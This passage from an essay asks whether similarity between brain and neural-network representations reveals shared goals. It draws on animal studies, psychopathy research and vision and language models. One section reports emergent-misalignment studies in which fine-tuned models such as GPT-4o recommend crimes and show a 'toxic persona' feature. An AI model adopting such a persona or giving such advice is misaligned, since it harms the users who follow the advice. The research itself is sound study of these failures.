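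Cortese and colleagues brought back 22 participants to test whether value causes people to keep a feature. While the participants lay in a scanner, they were paid for producing activity in visual cortex that matched one of the features, but weren't told what the payment depended on. They later played the game again. The four-way strategy fitted their choices better in 123 of 176 rounds in which the rewarded feature mattered, compared with 90 of 176 in which it did not. Attaching reward to a feature had made people more likely to build their strategy around it.

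Shared rewards can also produce similar changes in a brain and a network. In *Adaptive stretching of representations across brain regions and deep learning model layers*, Zhang, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues (2025) analysed recordings from two monkeys that watched moving coloured dots and responded by looking left or right. A cue indicated whether the colour or the direction of motion determined the correct response. The monkeys' neural activity differed more between colours when colour mattered, and more between directions when direction mattered. The researchers also trained a network on the same images and rewards, without a built-in attention mechanism, and its representations stretched along the relevant dimension too.

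So a representation can carry some information about a goal. The stretching shows that colour mattered to the monkeys, but it would presumably have been the same if the experimenters had swapped which responses earned a reward, because the monkeys would have had to make the same distinction between colours and act on it in the opposite way.

Researchers often choose measures that ignore the direction as well. Castegnetti, Zurita and De Martino (2021), in *How usefulness shapes neural representations during goal-directed behavior*, asked 30 people to imagine being stranded on an island and using household items either to light a fire or to anchor a boat. A wooden chair would be useful for the fire, and a safe would work as an anchor. In parts of the prefrontal cortex, items that were about equally useful for the current goal produced similar activity. Parts of the visual system represented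 what each item was similarly under both goals, though some visual areas also carried information about usefulness.

To find these patterns, Castegnetti and colleagues compared the brain data with the size of the difference in usefulness between each pair of items, |Vᵢ − Vⱼ|. Someone trying to prevent a fire would rank the chair and the safe in the opposite order, but the difference would be the same size. The researchers also trained a program to sort activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex into high and low usefulness under one goal, then tested it under the other. It was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the activity did carry some information about which items were more useful, though very little. But the program could learn which activity meant "useful" only because the participants had already rated the items.

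Even when a signal's direction is known, its meaning can depend on the task. The review *Under construction* reports that activity in this region can track different things depending on whether experimenters tell people to choose options they like or options they dislike. A strong signal may therefore mean that an option suits the instructions, whether or not the person would otherwise want it.

Traces of a particular goal can also fade as a system learns to do more things. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* reports that prefrontal activity in two macaques came to vary along fewer dimensions as they learned a single task, predicting a reward from a combination of colour and shape. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, found something similar in artificial networks. They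 generated stimuli from five underlying variables, comparable to colour and shape, and trained networks to sort them. When networks learned one sorting task, their representation collapsed onto the single dimension that task required, but when they learned ten, they recovered the general structure of all five variables.

A representation like that is useful for a new task, but we can infer little from it about any one of the old tasks. People do many different things with what they see and read, and developers train language models on text about almost everything. If Johnston and Fusi's result carries over, a person and a language model could develop similar representations mainly because they deal with the same world, and those representations might reflect little of what either of them wants.

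### How much a high score should change the estimate

A high similarity score is weak evidence of shared goals, as it is of a shared mechanism, if systems without them often score just as well. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. The following numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose there is a 10% chance, before any comparison, that a network shares a person's goals. Suppose also that a network with shared goals would reach a high score with probability 0.9, and a network without them with probability 0.8. After a high score, the chance of shared goals is

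(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.09 / 0.81 ≈ 0.11

A high score raises the estimate only from 10% to about 11%, because the likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.8, or 1.125. A low score would be stronger evidence and would reduce the estimate to about 5%.

The figure of 0.8 is high because a shared world, shared stimuli and training on many tasks could all produce a match without shared goals. High scores can be misleading even on the much simpler question of which model generated a set of data. Bertram and colleagues cite experiments by Avitan and Golan in which the model that had generated the data often scored lower than another model.

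Many weak results can add up if they are independent. Ten independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.125, would raise the estimate from 10% to about 27%. But ten brain comparisons are not independent if shared experience of the world explains all of them. If it explains the first high score, it also makes the next nine likely, so they add little evidence.

Even if shared goals guaranteed a high score, the estimated probability of shared goals would reach only 12%. As with shared mechanisms, a test is more useful if networks without shared goals would usually fail it. If those networks reached a high score with probability 0.1, the estimate would rise to 50%.

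Researchers could look for a test of shared motivation by training networks in the same environment with different, known rewards and seeing how often the networks trained on each reward matched the brain. They could concentrate on distinctions that matter for one goal but few others, such as which of two otherwise identical boxes contains food. They could also record activity in people and networks as they make choices, and check whether it changes in the same way in both when the rewards change.

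None of this would distinguish Vera from Otto if the measure still ignored the sign of their scores. Both would be equally likely to produce any given result, so the likelihood ratio would be exactly 1 however good the recordings were. Seeing how each responded to a party invitation would tell us more.

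## Cases in which the representation stays and the motivation changes

An animal can go from craving a food to refusing it within about an hour by eating its fill. Researchers have recorded from monkeys' brains while this happened to see which neurons' activity changes with the animal's appetite.

### Monkeys that had eaten enough

Yaxley, Rolls and Sienkiewicz (1988), in *The Responsiveness of Neurons in the Insular Gustatory Cortex*, studied two macaques that had gone about 18 hours without food. They recorded from the insula, which contains part of the primary taste cortex, the first area of cortex to receive taste signals. When they found a neuron that responded well to a food, usually a glucose solution, they fed the monkey 50 ml of it at a time until it wanted no more. They scored its enthusiasm from +2, when it reached for the food with its hands and mouth, to −2, when it pushed the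 food away or forced it out with its tongue.

They did this seven times, with a different neuron each time. The monkeys went from eagerly accepting the food to rejecting it, but the neurons' average response to it fell by only about 2%, which could easily have been chance. Responses to salt, acid and quinine did not change consistently either. A similarity matrix built from these responses would probably have looked much the same before and after the meal.

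Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the valuation circuitry, did change their responses as motivation changed. Rolls's review *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala* describes a typical neuron whose response to glucose dropped gradually to zero as the monkey filled up on it. The neuron still responded to blackcurrant juice, which the monkey still wanted.

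Seven neurons is a small sample, and Yaxley and colleagues accepted that hunger might affect other neurons in the same area. A later review, *Recent Advances in Neural Circuits for Taste Perception in Hunger*, includes the insula among the regions where taste responses depend on hunger. In people, *Prandial States Modify the Reactivity of the Gustatory Cortex* found that the primary taste cortex responded to sugar more slowly an hour after lunch, but not more weakly. Hunger may therefore have some effect on the primary taste cortex, but much less than on the orbitofrontal cortex.

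Critchley and Rolls (1996) cite recordings in which satiety did not change responses to the sight of food in inferior temporal cortex. Feather and colleagues report that the best networks match this region closely. If hunger makes no difference to activity there, a network could match that activity very well whether the monkey was hungry or full.

### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) reversed what rats wanted before the rats had any chance to learn that something had changed, whereas a full monkey has at least experienced eating.

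Researchers trained 12 rats in a chamber where a metal lever sometimes slid out of the wall with a distinctive sound. A tube then squirted a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. A second lever signalled sugar water, and a third signalled nothing. The rats soon turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall, but approached the sugar lever and nibbled it.

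After at least 50 pairings of lever and salt, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that create a strong appetite for salt, which the animals had never experienced. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without any solution. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached it, sniffed it and nibbled it. They also pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They had not tasted the salt since the injections, so they couldn't have learned that they would now like it. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change, so general excitement is an unlikely explanation. Several days later, when their sodium levels had recovered, the lever lost much of its attraction, although the rats had not tasted the strong solution again.

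In terms of the rule r = w · f, the lever still predicted the feature "very salty", but the weight on that feature had gone from negative to positive. Robinson and Berridge use a slightly different formula. Leaving out a term for later events, the pull of a cue is

r + log κ

where r is its learned value and κ depends on the animal's current state. In the state in which the rats learned about the lever, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so only the learned value matters. If that value is −2 (an invented number) and salt deficiency raises κ to 50, the pull becomes −2 + 3.9, or 1.9.

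The brain's valuation signals changed too. Robinson and Berridge examined other rats for Fos, a protein that builds up in recently active neurons. Rats that saw the salt lever while short of salt had much more Fos in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, than rats in their normal state. In a separate experiment, *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that a taste of salt normally lowered the activity of rats' dopamine neurons below baseline, but after salt depletion it produced larger peaks than sugar had.

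Nobody in the lever experiment recorded the neurons that stored the association between the lever and the salty taste. The rats approached that lever and ignored the third one, and Robinson and Berridge inferred from this that the association had survived. The representation of the taste itself may have changed somewhat, since *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* cites evidence that sodium appetite alters responses to salt as early as the hindbrain.

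The reversal also doesn't extend to everything a rat does. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge earlier experiments in which rats short of salt did not repeat an action that had once earned them salt until they had tasted salt while short of it. They suggest that their own rats changed at once because a distinctive cue was in front of them. If so, a rat can want the lever and still not work for the salt, so a single score for what it wants would be misleading.

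### Offenders who know the rules

Comparing AI to a sociopath whom ethics lectures won't reform assumes that the sociopath already knows what the lectures teach. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, tested this assumption on 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 men with no criminal record.

The men answered 21 moral dilemmas, such as whether to kill one person with a runaway trolley to save five. All three groups were more willing to cause harm impersonally, for example by flipping a switch, than through physical contact, such as pushing a man off a bridge. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The groups also gave similar answers to a questionnaire about matters such as keeping promises and not stealing. Cima and colleagues included the questionnaire in case the psychopathic offenders were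 lying about the dilemmas, but the offenders could have lied on it too.

Cima and colleagues tested so few people that their failure to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none. On four of the 11 dilemmas in which harming one person would benefit others, the psychopathic group was 20–40% more accepting of the harm. Cima and colleagues also asked "Would you X?", which is closer to a question about choice than about right and wrong. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* found a difference in choice. If that finding is right, Cima and colleagues may have had too few participants to detect the difference.

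Other researchers have argued that psychopaths' moral knowledge is damaged. According to *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies*, an influential study by Blair found that psychopathic patients had trouble telling moral violations, such as hitting a waiter, from breaches of convention, such as wearing pyjamas to a restaurant. Cima and colleagues reply that the scenarios in this line of research were written for children, and that adult psychopaths tended to call everything forbidden while young ones tended to call everything permissible. They see no reason why the same emotional deficit would have opposite effects at different ages.

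Most of the evidence suggests that moral knowledge is mostly intact in psychopathy. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) note that studies of explicit moral judgement had not found consistent deficits. *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites a meta-analysis by Marshall and colleagues that found only a small relationship between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgements. However, *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an online study suggesting that people high in psychopathy differ both in their understanding of what society accepts and in their own standards.

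People with psychopathy therefore seem to share most of other people's moral knowledge but behave very differently. This evidence is less direct than the evidence from monkeys, because Cima and colleagues measured answers and not brain activity. They mention a study by Glenn and colleagues in which people with psychopathy made normal judgements but had less activity in the amygdala, a region involved in fear and other emotions. So people can give the same answer to a moral question while their brains respond differently.

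### Language models trained on bad advice

Developers can fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples after its main training. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with code that contained security holes. The model then began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

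*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rates as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% for a broader set of 48. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. This suggests the implied intention mattered more than the code.

Training on data other than code can produce the same effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

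Wang and colleagues at OpenAI then looked for what had changed inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activity down into features, each a direction in the space of possible activity. They measured how much the average activity of each of 2.1 million features had risen after fine-tuning, and selected 1,000 with large increases. They added each of these to the original model's activity to test whether it caused harmful answers, and chose the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misalignment, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment.

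Similar results have come from smaller models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) raised misalignment in aligned models to as much as 62% by adding a single feature. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) traced the effect to attention heads, the components that move information between words. Three of the five most important heads were the same in every fine-tuned model, and restoring the five heads' original contributions reduced misalignment.

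Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf ran the same answers through a 14-billion-parameter model twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of the speaker as careful. The differences in activity lay along a few directions in a 5,120-dimensional space. Removing those directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random ones had no effect. But removing the identified directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so they may be needed for giving bad advice of any kind. In his runs with code, the security-course version produced at least as many misaligned answers as the insecure one, so the original contrast did not reappear in this model.

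### What a similarity score would register

Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o by adding the same multiple of one direction to its activity for every word at one layer. The original model gives ordinary answers, while the steered one recommends crimes. One can work out, without running the comparison, that the similarity measures would not distinguish the two versions at that layer. CKA ignores each unit's average, so adding a constant has no effect on it, and the two versions would have a CKA of exactly 1 on any set of sentences. RSA on distances would also give 1, because moving every point by the same amount leaves the distances unchanged. An encoding model that subtracts feature averages would make identical predictions of brain activity from either version.

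Later layers could differ, because the network transforms the shifted activity in complicated ways. Fine-tuning also changes activity in ways other than shifting its average. Even so, Wang and colleagues found the important features by looking for changes in average activity, which CKA discards.

No published study appears to have used RSA or CKA to compare a language model before and after training that changed its apparent aims, or to have compared how well the model predicted brain activity before and after such training. The closest evidence is indirect. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared model activity before and after narrow fine-tuning and found that it changed in fairly similar directions on training prompts and unrelated test prompts. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) tracked representations while training models back and forth between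 good and bad behaviour. The representations drifted in an oscillating way whether the model was getting better or worse, so the amount of drift did not show which way its behaviour was changing.

*SliceFine* (2025) reports CKA scores comparing representations before and after training on ordinary tasks. In the final layer, CKA stayed high for two tasks about whether sentences mean the same thing, but fell for tasks about sentiment and grammar as the researchers allowed larger updates. A large change need not be an important one, however. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on sentiment, translation and question answering. The layers that changed most were generally not those with most of the components responsible for performance.

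It is also uncertain how far the misaligned models' goals changed. In these experiments, misalignment mostly means that another language model judged an answer to be harmful. A model that recommends robbing a bank has only given advice, and it may be playing a villain without pursuing any outcome across different situations. *An Emergent Mirage* found the behaviour very sensitive to minor properties of the training data. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight models and 13 training datasets and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in quite different ways. Wang and colleagues also report that about 200 harmless examples reversed the effect of training on insecure code, which suggests a shallow change. But a shallow change can still have a large effect on what a model does, and a similarity score is most likely to miss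 this kind of change.

### Learning to follow instructions

Researchers have measured brain similarity before and after instruction tuning, a more common kind of training that uses requests paired with good responses. *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (Aw, Montariol and colleagues, 2023) compared eight models that had not had this training with 17 that had, using encoding models and fMRI recordings from three datasets of people reading or listening to sentences and stories.

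Instruction tuning raised encoding accuracy by a relative 6.2% on average, though the absolute changes were small. LLaMA-13B scored 0.220, while Vicuna-13B, a version trained on conversations with users, scored 0.229. The 33-billion-parameter versions scored 0.227 and 0.232. Aw and colleagues saw similar trends with RSA and CKA. Some larger models improved little or not at all, possibly because they were already close to the noise ceiling.

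The increase probably had little to do with wanting to help. Aw and colleagues trained one model on the same examples with the instructions removed, and its score still rose, but by less. Across models, encoding accuracy correlated strongly (0.81) with world knowledge, and they suggest that better access to this knowledge explains much of the improvement. Tuning did not generally make the models better at predicting which words slow human readers down. For half of them, the match with reading times stayed the same or got worse.

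Some studies find a larger effect. *Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?* (2025) tested 14 models on a different sentence task and reports that instruction tuning substantially improved their match with brain activity. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) found that prompting or fine-tuning models to specialise in a type of thinking improved their match with the corresponding brain regions. Training can clearly change brain scores, but a better score after instruction tuning could reflect better knowledge, closer attention to the task or a new disposition to help, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

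The similarity score can also fall while a model keeps an ability. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) compares two versions of BERT, one fine-tuned to match brain activity less well and the other to preserve the match. The first predicted the brain activity of six participants reading *Harry Potter* significantly worse than the second, but the two did not differ significantly in their ability to model language.

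### Something inside must change

If a system starts to act differently in the same circumstances, something inside it must have changed. One could therefore object that none of these cases shows a motivation changing while the representation stays the same. The monkeys' orbitofrontal responses changed, the salt-deprived rats had more active valuation circuitry, and the misaligned models had a more active toxic persona feature.

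The objection is correct about the system as a whole, but similarity studies compare only parts of it. A study of taste cortex would not detect most of what changes when a monkey eats until it is full. A comparison of one network layer would not detect a change in the readout that follows it, as with Vera and Otto. Even a change in the compared activity may be too small to affect the score much. If a layer has 100 uncorrelated dimensions with equal variance, and fine-tuning replaces one with something unrelated, CKA would fall only from 1 to 0.99.

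More specific measures can do better. Wang and colleagues could tell the misaligned models they studied from the aligned ones by the increased activation of the relevant features on a single prompt. But they knew which features to check because they had already compared well-behaved and badly behaved models. To find the corresponding activity in a person, researchers would likewise have to change what the person wants, for example by letting them eat until they are full, and see what changes in the brain.

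## Visual cortex and networks trained for different tasks

Researchers can change a network's training objective and see whether its similarity score changes too. They have done this most thoroughly for vision, comparing the brain with hundreds of networks trained in many ways.

### What "goal-driven" means

Much of this research goes back to *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and colleagues, 2014). The researchers recorded from 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques while the monkeys looked at 5,760 images for a tenth of a second each. The images showed objects from eight categories, including chairs, faces and fruit, at many sizes and angles, on unrelated backgrounds.

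The researchers also ran the images through thousands of small networks. They measured how well each network's output allowed a simple classifier to sort the images and an encoding model to predict the responses of the monkeys' neurons. The correlation between the two measures was 0.55 among 2,016 networks with randomly chosen designs and 0.78 among 2,043 networks they had optimised for sorting the images. The best of the optimised networks predicted the neurons' responses as well as networks they had selected specifically for predicting those responses.

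Yamins and colleagues then built a larger network, tuned it on objects entirely different from those in the test images, and found that it sorted the test images about as accurately as people did. Its output accounted for 48.5% of the explainable variation in the neurons' responses, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. A hypothetical model given every object's category explained significantly less of this variation, so the network must have captured more about the images than their categories.

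Researchers later called this approach goal-driven modelling, but the "goal" is a training objective, in this case accuracy at sorting images. The networks never selected an action to bring about an outcome, and a separate classifier used their output to sort the images.

Yamins and colleagues concluded that evolution or development had shaped this part of the brain to be good at recognising objects. That may well be right, but animals with very different aims all need to recognise objects. A dog that chases cats and a cat that runs from dogs both have to tell one animal from another.

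### Different training, similar scores

Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, compared nine networks with fMRI recordings of 24 people who looked at 62 images. The networks had between 25 and 825 processing steps. The researchers used RSA, but also gave some features more weight than others when this improved the match, and tested the result on new people and images. On average, untrained networks accounted for 12% of the explainable variation. Training alone raised this to 19%, reweighting the features alone raised it to 21%, and the two together raised it to 48%.

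After training and reweighting, the nine networks differed from one another no more than the people did. Before reweighting, 8 of the 36 pairs of networks differed by more than the people did. Networks with lower error rates in object recognition did not match the brain significantly better, although the error rates ranged from 4.9% to 20.9%.

All nine networks were trained on essentially the same task, sorting 1.2 million photographs into 1,000 categories. Storrs and colleagues therefore showed that the score hardly depended on a network's design. Other researchers have varied the training task.

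Some studies have used self-supervised networks, which learn without labels. In contrastive learning, a common method, a network learns to respond similarly to two altered copies of one photograph and differently to different photographs. *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation* found that such networks predicted activity in the brain's object-recognition pathway about as well as networks trained with category labels. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, a network trained without labels on varied photographs predicted activity in face-selective regions better than a network trained only on faces.

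*Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters* describes networks trained only to predict fMRI responses in regions selective for faces, bodies, written words and places. These networks predicted responses to new images about as well as the best networks trained on visual tasks, even though no animal's visual system developed to predict fMRI responses.

*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) cites a large comparison by Conwell and colleagues, among other work, as evidence that networks with very different designs and training match the brain about equally well, especially when the mapping between network and brain is flexible.

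Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions of activity from networks with different designs, tasks and training data. The dimensions that best matched the human brain were those that many networks had in common. Reducing each network to fewer than 10 of its most widely shared dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* reports that, among 162 networks, those with more widely shared dimensions predicted the activity of neurons in monkey inferior temporal cortex more accurately (r = 0.74).

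If Chen and Bonner are right, most of the similarity comes from the parts of a network that depend least on its training objective. Networks trained to name objects, tell photographs apart or imitate a scanner can all get similar scores, so nobody could infer the objective from the score. Inferring a goal would be harder still, because a system can learn a goal that differs from its training objective, as did the dog that delivered newspapers to get biscuits.

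The training objective makes some difference. Untrained networks usually predict brain responses less well than trained ones. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* found that networks trained on tasks that depend on what things are predicted V4 better than networks trained on tasks such as finding edges. V4 supplies much of the input to inferior temporal cortex. A network's prediction score can therefore help show what kind of information a brain area extracts.

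Better methods may also reveal more differences. An encoding model usually predicts brain activity from the network but not the reverse, so a network's score doesn't drop when it has features that the brain lacks. Thobani and colleagues recommend mapping in both directions, as one would when comparing two animals.

Networks with similar scores may also have the same shortcomings. *Limits to visual representational correspondence* (Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam, 2021) compared 14 networks with human fMRI responses to real and artificial objects. The networks did not fully capture how higher visual areas represented either kind of object, regardless of their design or training.

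### The comparison of 630 networks

Performance may matter more than the particular task. *Alignment between Brains and AI* reports that networks' benchmark scores correlate with their similarity to the brain, measured by CKA, at 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models. However, the correlation can be high even when no network matches the brain closely. For example, three networks with benchmark scores of 20, 40 and 60 and CKA scores of 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 would give a correlation of exactly 1.

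Performance accounts for about 79% of the variation in brain match among the language models, but only 28% among the vision models, based on the squared correlations. The 95% confidence interval for the language models' correlation runs from 0.79 to 0.94. It is probably too narrow, because many of the 36 models belong to a few families, such as Llama and Qwen, and so are not independent. The vision result also does not fit well with what Storrs and colleagues found, though their nine networks were too few to detect a correlation of 0.53 reliably.

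All the brain responses, including those compared with the language models, came from people looking at photographs. The language models processed captions that people had written for those photographs. *Alignment between Brains and AI* acknowledges that the language results therefore concern the meaning of what people saw. They do not show that the brain and the models process language in the same way.

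The language models matched the limbic network especially well, but this may not reflect motivation. In the brain map the researchers used, that network includes the orbitofrontal cortex, which is part of the valuation circuitry, but also the tips of the temporal lobes, which help to represent meaning. The people in the scanner also had nothing to choose or win.

The limbic result may also depend on the measure. *Convergent Transformations of Visual Representation in Brains and Models* (Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla, 2025) used eight people's scans from the same collection, but used RSA instead of CKA to compare them with networks. The language models matched the brain strongly only in and around the lateral occipitotemporal cortex, a region towards the back and side of the brain that responds to movement and social content. Elsewhere, the scores were mostly near zero or negative.

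Two further results in *Alignment between Brains and AI* suggest that the brain-match score has little to do with giving people what they want. The score had a correlation of 0.73 with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. This was lower than its correlation with the combined tests of knowledge and reasoning, though the confidence intervals overlap. A version of Google's Gemma fine-tuned with SimPO, a method that uses preferences between pairs of answers, matched the brain less well than the standard version, while a fine-tuned version of Llama matched it better than the original. In both cases, the brain match rose or fell with test performance.

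The pattern of scores was also almost identical across the four people, with correlations of 0.97 or higher, even though their motivations presumably differed.

### One world or overlapping needs

Researchers have proposed two main explanations for why such different systems converge. One is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues put forward in 2024 and named after Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. According to Bosch and colleagues, the hypothesis is that there is a single best way to represent the world, and that all sufficiently capable systems will approach it given enough data. Photographs and sentences are like different shadows of the same objects, so a vision model and a language model should end up with similar representations. Any remaining differences would be errors that disappear as systems improve.

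Bosch and colleagues prefer the Umwelt Representation Hypothesis. An Umwelt is the world as a particular kind of animal perceives it, which depends on its senses and on what matters to it. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people cannot, but do not see red. The hypothesis is that systems develop similar representations when they are subject to similar constraints. These constraints include an animal's surroundings, senses, body, energy supply and goals, and a network's design, training data and training objective. Differences between two systems need not be errors, because each system may suit its own circumstances.

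Bosch and colleagues argue that researchers have mostly tested networks with a very human Umwelt, or perceptual world. People took the training photographs, chose what to put in them and named the categories. Networks trained on very different data, such as the echoes a bat hears, might match the human brain much less closely.

This is a reasonable criticism of the evidence for a universal representation, including Chen and Bonner's. But the Umwelt hypothesis is hard to refute unless researchers specify the important constraints in advance. Otherwise they can attribute any match to shared constraints and any mismatch to different ones. Bosch and colleagues also accept that some representations may be universal, since almost any animal needs to detect solid objects in its way. The two hypotheses make similar predictions about most of the networks tested so far.

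They have different implications for motivation. If the Platonic hypothesis is right, capable systems will represent the world in the same way whatever their goals. A high similarity score would then be no evidence about those goals, and the more strongly someone believes in this convergence, the less they should infer about motivation from a high score. They could still predict that motivations will converge, but they would need a separate argument that systems which represent the world accurately will come to want the same things.

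The Umwelt hypothesis offers more hope of learning about goals from similarity, because it includes goals among the causes of similarity. A match would be some evidence that two systems have overlapping constraints, but they might overlap only in the photographs they have seen. Even when goals do affect representations, opposed goals can lead to similar ones. Bosch and colleagues point out that a hunting tiger needs to represent where its prey is. A gamekeeper who wants to protect that prey also needs to represent where it is.

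A mismatch might be more informative. Bosch and colleagues note that a network trained to recognise dog breeds picks up different features from one trained to detect tumours. A system that does not represent a distinction people need in order to pursue a goal is unlikely to share that goal. On the Platonic view, though, the mismatch might only mean that the system needs more training.

### Images that only a network finds alike

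Model metamers reveal differences between networks and human vision that comparisons using ordinary photographs can miss. To make one, researchers start with an image of random noise and adjust it until a network's activity at a chosen layer nearly matches its response to a photograph, such as one of a dog. If the network and human vision were insensitive to the same differences between images, the new image should also look like a dog to a person.

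Bosch and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Jenelle Feather and others, *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. An invariance is a change that a system ignores, such as a change in an object's position. People and networks both ignore many changes, but not all the same ones. The study tested this with metamers, which are artificial inputs made to produce nearly the same response in a network layer as a natural image or sound. People often could not recognise metamers made from a network's later layers.

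A network can therefore match the brain on thousands of photographs and still group other images in ways no person would. Bosch and colleagues also cite work in which networks predicted brain responses to natural scenes well but failed on synthetic images.

Such differences could matter even if a person and a machine nominally had the same goal. Suppose a robot wants to fill a house with dogs, and it counts anything that produces the right activity in its vision network as a dog. A person with that goal would get puppies, but the robot might hang pictures of coloured static on the walls instead.

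## Whether the brain's language system and language models share a prediction objective

Vision networks trained for different tasks match the brain about equally well, so it is hard to infer from a match what the visual system learned to do. But some researchers argue that language models match the brain's language system because both have the same objective, predicting upcoming words.

Even if people predict words while they listen or read, it doesn't follow that the brain's language system develops by getting better at these predictions, as a language model does. For example, a woman who has been married for thirty years may be able to finish her husband's sentences, but that doesn't show that she learned English by guessing how sentences would end.

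### The next-word objective

A language model such as GPT-2 gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its loss on the word that actually comes is −log p, where p is the probability it gave that word. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss, called the cross-entropy:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

N is the number of words in the text, and p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) is the probability of word t given all the words before it.

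Suppose a text reads "The dog fetched the newspaper and the slippers", and the model gives "newspaper" a probability of 0.5 and "slippers" a probability of 0.1. With natural logarithms, the losses on these two words are 0.69 and 2.30, and their average is 1.50. If training raises the probability of "slippers" to 0.2, the average falls to 1.15.

Training pushes a model's next-word probabilities towards the real frequencies, because overconfidence raises the average loss. If "newspaper" follows "The dog fetched the" 70% of the time, the average loss on whether it comes next is 0.61 when the model gives it a probability of 0.7, but 0.76 when the model gives it 0.9. To get these probabilities right, a model has to learn a good deal of grammar, meaning and general knowledge.

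The loss on a single word is also called its surprisal. Neuroscientists use it to estimate how unexpected the word is to a listener.

### Better predictors match the brain better

Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings. One set came from fMRI scans of people reading short passages, one from electrodes on the surface of the brain while people read separate sentences, and one from fMRI scans of people listening to stories about five minutes long. GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, did best overall. Its encoding accuracy was close to 100% of the noise ceiling for the passages and sentences, and 32% for the stories. However, the ceilings were low. For the sentences, 100% meant a raw correlation of about 0.17.

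Schrimpf and colleagues measured how well each language model predicted the next word in Wikipedia articles. Models that did this better also tended to match the brain better (correlation 0.44). Performance on GLUE, a set of tasks such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, did not correlate with how well models matched the brain. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to be better at predicting 180 people's reading times (correlation 0.67). Schrimpf and colleagues suggested from these results that prediction "may be a critical shared objective" of brains and language models.

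A correlation of 0.44 leaves about 81% of the variation in brain scores unexplained. Even before training, with random connections, GPT-2 XL reached about 51% of the noise ceiling on average across the three datasets. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as a sign that the network's design contributed to the match.

### Signs of prediction in the brain

Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, looked for signs that the brain predicts upcoming words. They recorded from 1,339 electrodes in nine people with epilepsy who listened to a 30-minute podcast. Another 50 people guessed each of the transcript's 5,113 words in turn. Their guesses were right 28% of the time on average, compared with 6% for always guessing "the". GPT-2 tended to give higher probabilities to words that more people guessed correctly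 (r = 0.79).

Nine patients listened to a podcast without being asked to predict upcoming words. Encoding models based on the meaning of each word predicted activity at 160 electrodes up to 800 milliseconds before the speaker said that word. Because neighbouring words are related, this activity might have reflected only the words already spoken. To test this, Goldstein and colleagues replaced the meanings with a random set of numbers for each word and removed pairs of words that recurred in the podcast. Some activity before a word still carried information about which word was coming.

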